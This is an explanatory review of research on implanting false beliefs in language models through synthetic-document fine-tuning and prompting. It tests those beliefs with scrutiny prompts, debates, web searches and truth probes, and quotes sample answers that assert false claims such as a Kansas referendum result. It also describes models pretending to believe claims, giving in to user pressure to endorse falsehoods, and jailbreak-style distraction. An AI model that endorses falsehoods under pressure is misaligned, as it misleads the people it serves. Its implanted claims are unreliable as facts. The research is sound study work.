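In one challenge, a short system prompt is used to tell the model that it has just been fine-tuned on something false. The model is asked to use common sense and first principles and to answer "according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught". Belief rates fell substantially in prompted models but only slightly in SDF models, where the trouble was mainly with some of the egregious claims.

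The published answers about the Kansas referendum are a clear example. Voters rejected the amendment in August 2022, but in the implanted story it passed by 52% to 48%. Despite the warning, the SDF model answered that "according to verified information" the amendment had passed. It also gave the invented margin and described a six-week abortion ban that took effect immediately. The prompted model answered from its "general knowledge" that voters had defeated the amendment, and used the real name, "Value Them Both", instead of the false story's "Value the Unborn". The AlphaEdit model also gave the true result, after claiming to be "not bound by any finetuning", although the researchers had edited its weights.

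Slocum and colleagues also varied how much the warning revealed. In the mildest version, they only asked the model to scrutinise its knowledge before answering. In a stronger one, they added that some of its recent responses had supported a false belief. In the strongest, they also told the model that someone had fine-tuned it to believe something false, so it should question even its deepest beliefs. More explicit warnings reduced belief slightly more in SDF models. In prompted models, even the mildest warning reduced belief a lot. The warning worked slightly better in the user's message than in the system prompt, mainly against prompted models.

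None of these warnings identifies the false belief. The researchers also took Wang and colleagues' post about SDF, which explains how a model might have been misled, and pasted it into the system prompts of models they had already trained. They first removed its references to the test claims, so the post gave no hint about which subject was involved. The models went on believing the claims as before.

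SDF beliefs survived distraction as well. People who try to get round a model's safety training often surround a question with unrelated, provocative remarks, which can weaken the effects of shallow fine-tuning. Slocum and colleagues added two to ten such remarks to their questions, and the SDF models' belief rates did not fall. Training had apparently taught the models more than a reflexive answer to familiar questions.

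### Asked to find the mistake

In the critique test, the model first sees a question and an answer that agrees with the false claim. The user then says that a different language model with some false beliefs wrote the text, asks exactly what is false in it, and asks for a final answer to the original question.

The request presupposes an error, so a cooperative model has to name one, and its choice is the informative part. In the Kansas example, the prompted model named the central falsehood, reporting that 59% of voters had rejected the amendment. The SDF model wrote a muddled sentence about whether courts were still blocking the six-week ban, then repeated that the amendment had passed.

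SDF models usually failed to find the falsehood except in the least plausible claims, where asking for a critique substantially lowered belief. For example, a model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Fine-tuning had evidently not erased the model's knowledge of the inverse square law, and a different kind of question was enough to bring it back. Tests using only physics problems would not have revealed this.

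In some cases, the model was less likely to find the error when the researchers told it that it had written the text itself than when they told it that another model had. Perhaps a model tends to stay consistent with text it believes it wrote.

In Context Comparison, where the model can read both versions, neither prompting nor SDF produced high belief in egregious claims either.

### Four turns of debate

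In the debate, Claude 4 Sonnet was instructed to point out contradictions that the claim creates and to convince the other model that the claim is false. In the published examples, the four turns are the original question and three rounds of objections. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while SDF models mostly kept it and often tried to convince their opponent by citing details from the universe context.

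Both Kansas debates start from the same false answer. The opponent asks the SDF model how a 52–48 result could have changed the law so immediately. The model replies that the amendment passed because rural turnout was unexpectedly high, and that lawsuits continued after the ban took effect. As the objections continue, it praises the opponent's "meticulous analysis" and concedes that the narrow margin shows a deeply divided electorate, but it never questions that the amendment passed.

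The prompted model is just as firm at first. When its opponent asks why campaigners who promised "reasonable restrictions" would bring in a six-week ban, the model answers that political movements often use moderate language to win a first step. After the second round of objections, it writes that "upon re-reading the original text" it may have repeated a story that doesn't entirely add up, but it still maintains that the amendment passed. After the third, it calls its account problematic, apologises, and promises to be more accurate in future, but it never reports that voters rejected the amendment.

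A judge might reasonably mark that last reply as ambiguous, in which case it would not count towards the belief rate at all.

The opponent's arguments were also fairly weak, so resisting them was a modest achievement. A margin of only four points doesn't change whether an amendment passed, and the opponent never gave the actual result in either debate. Several of its messages break off mid-sentence. The two debates also differed, because the opponent responded to what each model wrote and was noticeably harsher with the prompted model.

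In a more demanding variant, the researchers confronted the SDF models with facts about the world from outside the story that are hard to reconcile with each implanted claim. The models still did not abandon their beliefs. They often replied that the matter required "a nuanced understanding", which is vague enough to allow both the outside fact and the implanted claim to be true.

Sutradhar and Roger tried a shorter form of pressure on Qwen3-8B. A user asks the model whether it is sure of its answer, then says that authoritative sources contradict the answer, which gives the model two chances to retract. Ordinary SDF models, each trained on one fact, resisted the pressure best. The original model with the fact in its prompt did worst, and the model trained to absorb facts from a tag fell in between. Reinforcement learning helped the tag-trained model, but that model still did worse than the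 ordinary SDF models.

Their score is the share of conversations in which the model still asserts the false fact at the end. It combines how often the model accepted the fact with how well it then resisted challenge, whereas retention would separate the two. The improvement from training is still informative because the tag-reading model had never trained on the facts in these tests, so the claim existed only in its context, as it did for the original model. How easily a model gives up a claim in its context therefore seems to depend partly on how it was trained to read that context.

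Sutradhar and Roger also asked questions that assumed the true fact, so a model had to contradict the user to side with the false one. On these questions, ordinary SDF did best in every class of claim, and reinforcement learning made the tag-reading model slightly worse.

### Thinking for longer

If an implanted claim conflicts with other things a model knows, more time to think might bring the conflict to light. Slocum and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-32B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, after installing six claims in it by SDF. They lengthened the reasoning in four ways:

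- They asked for 0, 2, 10 or 30 steps of thought.
- They gave directions that called for increasingly long and rigorous analysis.
- They told the model to think aloud for a simulated period, from five seconds to a full working day.
- They forced an exact length, by cutting off reasoning that ran too long and preventing the model from stopping too early.

Each time, the researchers also told the model to consider how reliable its knowledge was and whether it contradicted other known facts. None of the methods consistently reduced belief, and Context Comparison gave much the same result as the open-ended questions. They stopped at about 1,200 tokens of reasoning because the model only repeated itself after that.

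The written reasoning helps to explain why. Models that initially favored one version switched to the other in 10% of cases or fewer. In one example about cakes, Qwen3-32B's reasoning includes 350°F as common advice and compares the two temperatures, but its final answer is 450°F. When models did switch, it was usually from false to true on egregious claims and from true to false on more plausible ones. Extra reasoning seems to have moved models towards whichever version had more support in their weights, and it didn't reliably lead them towards the truth.

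The choice of claims made this an easy test to pass. Two of the six were about the Kansas vote and an advisory committee's vote on Relyvrio, and reasoning alone cannot establish how people voted. The two egregious claims were about the baking temperature and the custom of marking code with "ignore below", which are largely matters of convention. The full set of 24 includes claims that a model could refute by reasoning from arithmetic or physics, such as that honeybees break the sound barrier, and using these would have made the test harder.

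Slocum and colleagues suggest that current training doesn't reward models for questioning their own firmly held beliefs, and that future training might. Qwen3-32B dates from 2025, so later models may already behave differently. The experiment didn't test prompted models, so it doesn't show whether longer reasoning would affect a claim in the context more than one in the weights.

### Giving up a claim or following an instruction

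In their summary, Slocum and colleagues infer from these results that "prompting does not truly change a model's underlying beliefs". The Kansas answers support the view that a prompt leaves older knowledge in place, since the prompted model could still give the amendment's real name and the real share of the vote. It is less clear that a model that drops a claim under pressure never believed it.

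A prompted model may drop the claim because it is good at following instructions. It may treat the instruction to answer from belief, "not what you were taught", as an order to ignore its prompt, since the passage about Kansas in that prompt is the obvious candidate for what it was taught. An SDF model gets the same instruction with no such passage in its context, so it has to identify which of its many beliefs is false. In the notation introduced earlier, an instruction to ignore the context $c$ can bring $p_\theta(y \mid x, c, d)$ back close to $p_\theta(y \mid x)$, but it can't turn the trained weights $\theta'$ back into $\theta$.

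To settle the matter, it would help to know how Slocum and colleagues combined the prompt that installed a claim with the prompt that challenged it, but their methods appendix doesn't explain this. The published Kansas transcript contains only the challenge and the question. The installing prompt was presumably in the context as well, because the prompted model ends its answer by correcting "the initial statement", and no such statement appears in the transcript. If the challenge came directly after the installing prompt, the model could easily have read the challenge as a correction of that prompt.

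The contrast between the Kansas examples fits the obedience explanation. The prompted model rejected the claim outright after two sentences of instruction that contained no argument about Kansas, but only apologised and hedged after three rounds of argument. If it had rejected the claim because it reconsidered the evidence, one would expect the arguments to have had more effect. However, these are single examples, and the prompted models' belief rates also fell in debate.

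Other results suggest that obedience is not the whole explanation. The mildest warning was a request that the model scrutinise its knowledge. It did not mention fine-tuning or teaching, yet it also lowered prompted models' belief substantially. A model could still take this request as permission to discount the prompt, but is unlikely to take it as an order. In the critique test, obedience explains why each model named an error, but not why the prompted model named the right one. In the debate, the opponent was a user, and a model has no obvious reason to put a user's wishes above its system prompt.

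A control with a true claim would help separate the explanations. Researchers could give an unmodified model a true report of an event that happened after the model's knowledge cutoff, then issue the same warning. If the model dropped the true report as readily as the false ones, its behaviour would reflect how it treats prompts in general and reveal little about whether it had believed the reports.

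Even if the model did reconsider, it may have believed the claim beforehand. A cook who reads in a new book that cakes need 450°F, and later learns that the book is full of misprints, will go back to 350°F. The cook believed the figure, but only because of the book. Prompted claims seem to depend on the prompt in the same way, since a prompted model often names the prompt as its source. Before reinforcement learning, even Sutradhar and Roger's tag-reading model sometimes treated the fact as an instruction, writing in its reasoning that "the provided facts state" it. A claim that the model believes only because of its source is shallow by the standard of belief depth, and challenging the source should be enough to remove it.

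### Pretending, and answers that could do harm

To test whether SDF models were only pretending to believe, Slocum and colleagues ran a control in which they gave the original model the false universe context, said it was false, and told the model to pretend it was true. This model usually answered ordinary questions as if the context were true, but its belief rate dropped when it was also told to scrutinise its reasoning. SDF models' belief rates barely changed under similar instructions, so the researchers conclude that these models are not simply pretending.

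The control shows that the test can expose a model that has been told to pretend, but it is less useful for interpreting prompted models. When a model is told to pretend and then told to answer from its real beliefs, the second instruction cancels the first, and a competent model will obey the second. In the honey replication, the warning did not tell the model to answer from its actual beliefs, so the model kept pretending. Under Slocum and colleagues' wording, a prompted model and a pretending model may both drop the claim because they are obeying the later instruction, whatever either of them believed.

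Another test avoids the problem by giving the model a reason to stop pretending rather than telling it to. The researchers wrote scenarios in which a false answer would cause real harm. To take an invented example, a patient might be about to abandon another treatment because of Relyvrio's supposedly excellent trial results. A model that believes the results could recommend the drug in good faith, while one that is only pretending would face a conflict between keeping up the pretence and its training to avoid harm.

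In these scenarios, the pretending model sided with the false claim much less often than the SDF model did, both for subtle claims and for events before the knowledge cutoff. This is better evidence than the scrutiny test that SDF models believe the claims, because nothing in the scenarios cancels an earlier instruction. The bleach experiment showed no such gap, but its fine-tuning had probably not installed the claim properly.

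The control in the harm scenarios was again a model instructed to pretend that a false claim was true. The prompted models in the main comparison were instead given persuasive text arguing that the claim was true. Running the harm scenarios on those models would test more directly than the scrutiny prompts do whether a model that abandons a claim under challenge didn't believe it. If they also kept their answers when a patient's health was at stake, it would be hard to call their acceptance mere role-play.

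### Contrary evidence from a web search

In all the challenges so far, the model reconsiders information it already has. SDF beliefs were much less robust when the model received new information. Slocum and colleagues asked SDF models an open-ended question about the implanted claim in a simulated agent setting, where a model can call on tools. They wrote the beginning of the response themselves, in which the model runs a web search that returns the full true universe context, and the model then completed the answer. Belief in the implanted claims fell substantially.

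The researchers also ran the test in reverse. They asked the original model the same questions and had the search return the false universe context, which conflicts with what the model learned in pre-training. For most kinds of claim, the original model adopted the falsehood about as often as the SDF models had returned to the truth.

The debate lacks this comparison with genuine knowledge, since the opponent attacked only false claims. A challenge can reveal something about belief only if genuine knowledge would survive it. The original model gave up the true facts after a single search result. If abandoning a claim under pressure means a model never believed it, then the original model never believed those facts either. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, a persuader also argued the same Llama model out of many correct answers within four messages.

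The symmetry in some ways favours SDF. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pre-training leaves the original model with log odds of −5 on the false claim, that SDF raises them to +5, and that a search result adds or subtracts 6. Adding them follows the formula that Bigelow and colleagues proposed for evidence in context.

| Invented example | Log odds before | Log odds after the search | Probability of the false claim |
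|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, search supports the claim | −5 | +1 | 0.7% → 73% |
| SDF model, search contradicts the claim | +5 | −1 | 99.3% → 27% |

The original model ends up at 73% for the false version and the SDF model at 73% for the true one. If search results carry equal weight in both directions, similar outcomes would mean that SDF has made the false claim about as firm as pre-training had made the true one. Belief depth is defined by comparison with pre-trained knowledge, so that would count as a success, even though the SDF model's retention in this example is only about 27%.

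In practice, however, this is a drawback, because an SDF model that works as an agent may look up the subject on which its trainers misled it. Slocum and colleagues advise anyone who deploys such a model to keep it from being exposed to detailed evidence against the claim.

They also compared different ways of presenting the same evidence. Each time, the model received a whole universe context, either supporting or contradicting its belief. The evidence had the least effect in a system prompt, more in a user message, and the most as a web search result. In user messages, the effect grew as the user presented the evidence with more confidence and authority. In every form, the evidence changed the models' answers much more than debates about contradictions or instructions to scrutinise their beliefs did.

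Slocum and colleagues interpret the order as reflecting authority, with web documents carrying the most. Presentation also mattered in experiments by Du and colleagues, where some wordings of a claim persuaded models more consistently than others. But Slocum and colleagues' forms of evidence differ in more than authority. A search result arrives after the question, and in this experiment it followed a search the model appeared to have chosen to run. Developers also train models to base their answers on tool results. Any of these differences could make search results more effective even if the model doesn't judge them more trustworthy.

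The ordering matters for the main comparison between the two routes because that comparison used system prompts to install beliefs through context. Those prompts were more convincing than a pasted universe context, but they still presented evidence for the false claim in the position where evidence had moved models least. A weaker form of evidence may leave a claim with lower log odds, and a model will abandon such a claim sooner under challenge, even if the claim scored as well beforehand. Some of the prompted models' fragility may therefore come from the use of system prompts rather than from context in general.

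A claim from a search result might be harder to dislodge than one from a prompt, but evidence that easily changes a model's answers doesn't necessarily change them for long. A later search with the opposite result could reverse them just as quickly. Slocum and colleagues measured how far each form of evidence shifted the models' answers, but they did not subject claims from search results to the scrutiny, critique and debate that prompted claims had failed to withstand.

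## Testing how the belief is represented inside the model

A prompted model that drops a claim under challenge may have disbelieved it all along, or it may be following the latest instruction. It is hard to tell which from the model's answers alone, so Slocum and colleagues also examined its activations.

### Finding a direction for truth

A model's activations at each layer include a vector $h$ for every token, which in Llama 3.3 70B is a list of 8,192 numbers. Researchers usually read the vector for the last token of a statement, because information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so no earlier token's vector can reflect the whole statement.

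A truth probe receives $h$ and never sees the words. The usual kind is a logistic regression:

$$p(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}.$$

Here $w$ is a vector with as many entries as $h$, and $b$ is a single number. To train the probe, researchers run statements they already know to be true or false through the model and record $h$ for each one. They then adjust $w$ and $b$, without changing the language model, until the formula gives high probabilities to the true statements and low probabilities to the false ones.

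Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, explain probes using an imaginary model with two-dimensional activations. Suppose training a probe on these activations gave $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = -0.5$.

| Statement (invented numbers) | $h$ | $w \cdot h + b$ | Probability of "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (1.5, 0.5) | 2.0 | 88% |
| Paris is in Spain | (−0.5, 1.0) | −2.5 | 8% |
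| Penguins are birds | (2.5, 2.5) | 2.0 | 88% |

The probe gives the two true statements the same probability, even though they lie far apart, because the line between them is perpendicular to $w$. It measures only how far a point lies along $w$.

When a probe has thousands of adjustable numbers and only a few hundred training statements, many directions will separate those statements perfectly, including some that have nothing to do with truth. The probe therefore needs to be tested on statements unlike the ones it was trained on.

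### Both claims have to change places

Slocum and colleagues trained their standard probe on 200 true and false statements, none of which concerned the implanted claims. They built the statements from multiple-choice questions about entries in DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia. They read the activations at layer 35 of the edited Llama 3.3 70B, a little under halfway through the network, and checked that the probe also worked on other collections of simple statements.

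They then took multiple-choice questions with one option that matched the implanted claim and one that matched the reference claim, and added each option to the question to make two statements. A question counted towards the implanted belief rate only if the probe classified the statement with the implanted claim as true and the one with the reference claim as false.

The following readings, again invented, are for five questions about baking temperature. The probe calls a statement true if its probability is above 50%.

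| Question | 450°F version | 350°F version | Counts as implanted belief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 10% | Yes |
| 2 | 81% | 34% | Yes |
| 3 | 74% | 66% | No, both read as true |
| 4 | 41% | 22% | No, both read as false |
| 5 | 12% | 95% | No |

The implanted belief rate is 2/5, or 40%. Judging by the 450°F version alone would give 60%, and comparing the two versions' scores would give 80%. The rule is also stricter than the one for the model's written answers, where the judge discards ambiguous cases. Discarding questions 3 and 4 here would give 2/3, or about 67%. Random guessing would score about 25%, since both guesses have to match the implanted belief.

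### The standard probe does not separate the two routes

Even by this strict rule, prompting and SDF both produced high belief rates for most claims, but not for the most egregious ones. The probe classified the implanted claims as true and the original facts as false. In their shorter summary, Slocum and colleagues say that both methods fool standard truth probes.

According to the paper's introduction, the model represents prompted claims differently from what it really knows, which shows that in some sense it "knows" they are false. The standard probe's results don't support this conclusion and, if anything, are evidence against it. Only a second test, in which the probe's training data include implanted claims, could support it.

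### Probes trained to catch implanted claims

A standard probe is trained to separate ordinary truths from ordinary falsehoods, so it might miss some other difference between implanted falsehoods and truths. Slocum and colleagues therefore trained an adversarial probe to find any single direction that identifies implanted falsehoods while still classifying true statements as true.

They used a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, for this test because they wanted to implant many claims at once. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones, and added 20 subjects on which they implanted nothing. They trained a probe at layer 15 on 59 of these 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for every subject. For example, the training data for the probe tested on the Kansas vote included the other implanted falsehoods but nothing about Kansas.

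These probes could tell most implanted falsehoods from true statements, whichever method had implanted them. The only exceptions were claims about recent events implanted by SDF. The probes missed every such claim about an event after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five about events before it, for a total of at most eight of the 20.

For the claims that escaped detection, the experiment shows that a direction learned from 59 other subjects doesn't carry over. Slocum and colleagues call these claims linearly indiscriminable from genuine knowledge, which is slightly too strong if it means that no direction separates them. With thousands of dimensions, a probe trained on statements about the Kansas vote could almost certainly find a direction that sorted them correctly.

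The result for events after the cutoff is also weaker evidence about SDF, because models often favour the false version of these events before any fine-tuning and may already represent it much like a truth. The three earlier events are better evidence because the pre-training data included reports of what really happened.

According to the summary, the adversarial probes classified only the most plausible SDF claims as true. This implies that they classified prompted claims as false, even those about events after the training cutoff. The model had no way of knowing that those claims were false, so the probes must have detected something other than such knowledge. They may have detected the same thing in other prompted claims.

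The probe's results also do not match the models' behaviour well. When a critic argued against subtle falsehoods, such as the one about Roman concrete, SDF models mostly defended them, yet the adversarial probe detected these falsehoods.

### What else the probe could detect

Synthetic documents use a somewhat different mix of words from ordinary text, and this might leave a trace on the claims a model learns from them, whether or not it believes those claims. Krasheninnikov and others have found that activations can also reflect how recently a model trained on something, and the model always learns implanted claims last.

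The 20 implanted truths control for this. A probe that classified everything learned from synthetic documents as false would misclassify them too, so training pushes it towards a direction that ignores traces of synthetic training. When Slocum and colleagues removed the implanted truths from the probe's training data, it classified more of the claims about events before the cutoff as false. It still classified two of those claims, and all the claims about later events, largely as true. SDF therefore leaves traces of synthetic training, but they weren't enough for the probe to identify every false claim. The researchers ran this version partly because a capable model might notice the same traces and become suspicious of the claims.

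The control removes only traces that the true and false documents share. If the model that wrote the documents presented falsehoods as surprising more often than truths, a probe could use that difference. To see what the probes had picked up, Slocum and colleagues analysed one of them with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many directions, called features, that each tend to respond to a recognisable kind of text. They examined by hand the 20 features that overlapped most with the probe.

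Some of the features did concern falsehood. One responded to conspiracy theories, such as the idea that nuclear bombs don't exist, which resembles the implanted claim that the Berlin Wall was not real. Others responded to words for what is normal as opposed to unusual. Slocum and colleagues suspect that these features respond to the many words for surprise in the synthetic documents. A probe that relies on them picks up the style of the model that wrote the documents, which is no reason to think that the trained model disbelieves the claims.

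Another group of features responded to hypothetical scenarios, which suggests that the model may represent some implanted claims a little like the premise of a "what if" question. This is the most interesting result for belief depth, because treating a claim as hypothetical falls short of believing it. But it comes from one probe and a manual reading of its main features, so it cannot show how far the model treats any particular claim as hypothetical.

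### A conversation can reverse the readings

To use a probe to settle whether prompted models believe their claims, we first need to know whether it detects what the model believes or what the current text treats as true. The two are the same in most text. For example, a well-trained model would accept the statements that the surrounding text supports in an ordinary encyclopaedia article.

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined how a model represents both the answer it would give and the one it would not. This experiment, mainly on Google's Gemma 3 27B, is separate from the earlier comparison of context with fine-tuning, which Lampinen also led. The researchers asked yes-or-no questions, supplied each possible answer in turn, and read the model's activations as it processed the word "Yes" or "No".

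The first test used a deliberately silly prompt in which a user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer, followed by two examples. Gemma's accuracy on general factual questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%. A probe trained without any such prompt also reversed, so that false answers now lay further along the "factual" direction than true ones. The probe had apparently learned to detect the answer appropriate to give, which is usually but not always the true one.

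To remove this weakness, Lampinen and colleagues trained new probes on the same questions both with and without the opposite-day prompt. The new probes had to label the true answer as true even while the model was giving the false one. They summarised the readings with a margin:

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\right],$$

where $q_i$ is a question, $a_i^+$ its factual answer, $a_i^-$ its non-factual answer, and $\phi$ the probe's score before conversion to a probability. If the factual answer to one question scores 3 and the other −2, that question adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation changes the scores to −1 and 2, it contributes −3. A negative margin means that the probe now has the answers the wrong way round.

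They then replayed two conversations to Gemma as if it had taken part in them. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness, and in the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. The margin for general factual questions stayed roughly the same, but the margin for questions on the subject of the conversation became negative in both cases, even with the sturdier probes. Gemma's answers followed a similar pattern.

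| Questions | Correct with no conversation | Correct after the consciousness conversation | Correct after the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | Not applicable |
| Chakras | 77.8% | Not applicable | 0% |

The correct answers to the consciousness questions are disputable, since the researchers scored a claim to have subjective experiences as non-factual, so the chakras conversation is the clearer case. It worsened the model's answers about its own identity as well as about chakras.

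The readings changed in much the same way whether Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation or the researchers replayed someone else's. The researchers also replayed an argument, written by a large language model, between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it. Gemma's readings swung back and forth with the speaker. After the chakras conversation, a single further exchange in which the model criticised its earlier answers moved the readings much of the way back towards the truth.

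A story about a civilisation inside the sun, presented as fiction, had much less effect and barely changed the readings on related questions. Gemma therefore does not automatically represent what it has just read as true. It seems to matter whether the text presents the claims as the model's own assertions.

Lampinen and colleagues favour a role-play explanation, in which the model's representations adjust to fit the part it is playing and its underlying knowledge or beliefs need not have changed. The swings during the argument fit this explanation well, since a believer would not be expected to change sides with every speech. However, they tested only a few conversations, and the smallest Gemma model they tried, with 4 billion weights, showed little change. The 12-billion-weight model behaved much like the largest one.

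These findings change what the standard probe can show about prompting and SDF. A system prompt that argues for 450°F gives the model a text in which 450°F is true, and a high probe score may reflect only that text. An SDF model has no such text in its context when it processes the statement, so an equally high score must come from its weights. Prompting and SDF can therefore produce the same score for different reasons, as they did when the models used the claims in other tasks.

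### Giving in without changing the representation

The chakras and consciousness conversations were not attempts at persuasion. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) uses dialogues closer to persuasion, in which a user keeps pressing a false claim. In one example, a model corrects the claim that swimming after a meal causes dangerous stomach cramps, holds its position through three rounds of pushback, and endorses the claim on the fifth turn. The paper uses probes on layer 23 of Qwen2.5-14B to try to predict early in the dialogue whether the model will eventually give in. Such a prediction could succeed because the activations show doubt about the claim or a readiness to agree with the user.

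Models' written reasoning suggests that their answers can change without their beliefs changing. According to *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026), when strong reasoning models give in to repeated pressure, their reasoning most often stays correct to the end and only the final answer changes.

Adopting a character can also leave a model's representations largely unchanged. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, gave Llama 3.3 70B system prompts describing 15 historical personas, including Charles Darwin. They then tested false statements that the persona would have believed, such as that an invisible ether carries light waves, and compared them with falsehoods on the same subjects that the persona would have rejected. Llama answered as the character every time it was asked about its identity, such as its name or birthplace. The probe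 readings moved much less. They favoured the falsehoods that the persona would have believed over the others, but moved little towards the readings of true statements.

This seems to contradict Slocum and colleagues, who found that prompted falsehoods read as true in the same model. The placement of the statements probably doesn't explain the difference. Sturgeon and colleagues put them in the user's turn and Slocum and colleagues put them in the model's, but rescoring the persona results with the statements in the model's turn did not change them significantly. However, the scores measure different things, since one counts classifications that flip and the other measures an average movement.

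The prompts differ more. Slocum and colleagues' prompt contained arguments for one particular claim, while a persona prompt describes Darwin's life and the limits of his knowledge, and the model has to infer what he thought about light. If that is the reason, a model's readings depend on the claims about the subject in its context. In the chakras conversation, the model's supposed earlier replies included the false claims explicitly. Playing a role would not be enough to change the readings, so the role-play explanation of the Gemma results would be at least incomplete.

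Sturgeon and colleagues also fine-tuned models in three ways. Persona fine-tuning uses 300 questions answered in character. Open Character Training first trains the model to prefer answers that fit a written description of the character, then trains it on the character's descriptions of itself. The third method produces emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely. The researchers scaled the probe scores so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, and called the rise in a falsehood's score its lift.

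| Training on Llama 3.3 70B | Lift of the relevant falsehoods | Defends a falsehood when challenged | Reasons from it in another task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row uses different falsehoods. Its lift is for statements that deny or endorse historical atrocities, while the behavioural tests cover a wider set, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Even so, the character-trained model defended its falsehoods about as often as the misaligned one did, though its lift was less than half as large. Persona fine-tuning changed the weights but hardly changed the readings. None of these models had trained on synthetic documents that argue for a claim, so the experiment doesn't show how much SDF would have raised the scores.

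Fine-tuning can also change the direction that represents truth inside a model. In Llama, the misalignment training rotated this direction by about 55 degrees. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore trained a new probe for each fine-tuned model, much as Slocum and colleagues trained theirs on the edited model. For the misaligned models, the original probe gave lifts at least as large as those from the new probes, so the new probes had not created the effect.

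### What a probe needs to show to count as reading belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements that a representation should meet, each to some degree, to count as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

Accuracy means the readings should mostly be correct on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs. The standard probe was accurate on several collections of simple facts. Accuracy alone is weak evidence, though, because other properties coincide with truth on any set of well-established facts. A probe might instead have learned to detect statements that are easy to verify online, or that most Westerners believe. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes by Azaria and Mitchell that were right more than 80% of the time on common facts. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40%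 and 60%.

The adversarial probe does not fit this requirement well, because it is trained with every implanted falsehood labelled false, whether or not the model believes it. If SDF had convinced the model that cakes need 450°F, a probe that correctly read the model's beliefs would classify that statement as true, and the training would penalise it for doing so. An adversarial probe can show that a model represents implanted falsehoods differently from truths, but it is poorly suited to showing that the model disbelieves them, because it is trained to find a difference either way.

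A set of readings is coherent if it obeys logic, so that a statement and its negation aren't both read as true, and if rewording a statement doesn't change its reading. Slocum and colleagues' rule that both claims must flip is a modest check for coherence. The probes on small Llama models described earlier did less well, since the probability of a claim's consequences could rise by much more than the probability of their negations fell.

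Uniformity requires the same method of reading beliefs to work across subjects. Testing an adversarial probe on a subject outside its training data checks this directly. Lampinen and colleagues' results are harder to classify. After the conversation about chakras, the direction still sorted general facts correctly but sorted claims about chakras the wrong way round. Either the model's belief about chakras had changed, or the direction no longer represented truth for that subject. Herrmann and Levinstein would count the second case as a failure of uniformity, but the readings are the same in both cases.

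The last requirement, use, is that the representation should affect what the model writes. A probe can find information in the activations that doesn't affect the answer. To test for use, researchers alter the activations along the supposed truth direction and see whether the output changes accordingly. Marks and Tegmark did this by pushing activations from "true" towards "false" and checking whether a model's judgements of statements got worse.

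Lampinen and colleagues could not test their main probes in this way, because those probes read the activations after the answer had appeared. Instead, they altered activations just before the answer, along a related direction. This made Gemma more inclined to say yes when there was no conversation in the context, but more inclined to say no after the chakras conversation. After the consciousness conversation, it had roughly the same effect as with no conversation. The same direction can therefore have opposite effects in different contexts.

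Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether beliefs must also be stable over time. They suggest that some of a model's beliefs should perhaps survive most new information within a single conversation. Readings that change with each speaker in an argument would fail this requirement, which is a reason not to call them beliefs. But the requirement wouldn't automatically favour SDF. The facts that Gemma's conversations reversed came from pre-training, so a belief that SDF had made equally deep might be just as easy to reverse.

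## What the comparison implies for changing a model's values in conversation

In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, models often gave up false claims that came from a system prompt but kept most of the claims they had learned through SDF. This could suggest that conversation changes a model's values only superficially, and that deeper change requires training. But a limit on what conversation can change could mean several things, and experiments on facts are more relevant to some of these than to others.

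### What a ceiling could limit

There could be a limit to how far conversation can change a model's answers and actions. The experiments on false facts give little evidence of one, because prompted models used the false claims in related tasks about as often as SDF models did.

It could also limit how well a new stance resists challenge. Prompted and SDF models differed most in this resistance, so any argument for a limit on how far conversation can change a model's values has to rely mainly on that difference.

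Finally, a new stance adopted in conversation, like a new fact, disappears once the text behind it leaves the context, unless software such as a memory feature puts the text back.

### The argument for a ceiling on resistance

Getting from the fact experiments to a ceiling on values takes five premises:

1. Under challenge, models give up claims from a system prompt more readily than claims from SDF.
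2. They do so because they believe the prompted claims less deeply, and not just because they follow the latest instruction.
3. A persuasive dialogue installs a claim no more deeply than a system prompt does.
4. Values respond to prompting, training and challenge in the same way as facts.
5. The weakness comes from using context at all, so training models differently would not remove it.

If all five are true, conversation cannot give a model a value that withstands challenge as well as one from training.

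Slocum and colleagues directly measured the difference between prompted and fine-tuned beliefs under challenge. But the difference may not reflect shallow belief, because a model could have read some of their challenges as instructions to disregard its prompt. Nobody has compared claims from a dialogue with claims from a system prompt.

Sutradhar and Roger's tag-reading model is evidence against the idea that the weakness is inherent in context. Training raised its belief rate for facts in its prompt, although it still resisted pushback less well than SDF models did. Sutradhar and Roger also examined its activations with a Jacobian lens, which translates activations from the middle of the network into the words they point towards, and counted words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken". In the original model, a false fact in the prompt produced far more of these words than an empty prompt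 did, but in the tag-reading model it produced no more than a true fact did.

The lens could miss a model's doubt about a claim if that doubt doesn't produce any of the words on the list. It may also read the trained model less accurately, because Sutradhar and Roger fitted it to the original model. Still, both the lens readings and the model's answers suggest that training can strengthen belief in the context.

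### Why values need a different test

The assumption that values behave like facts has had the least testing, since Slocum and colleagues implanted only factual claims.

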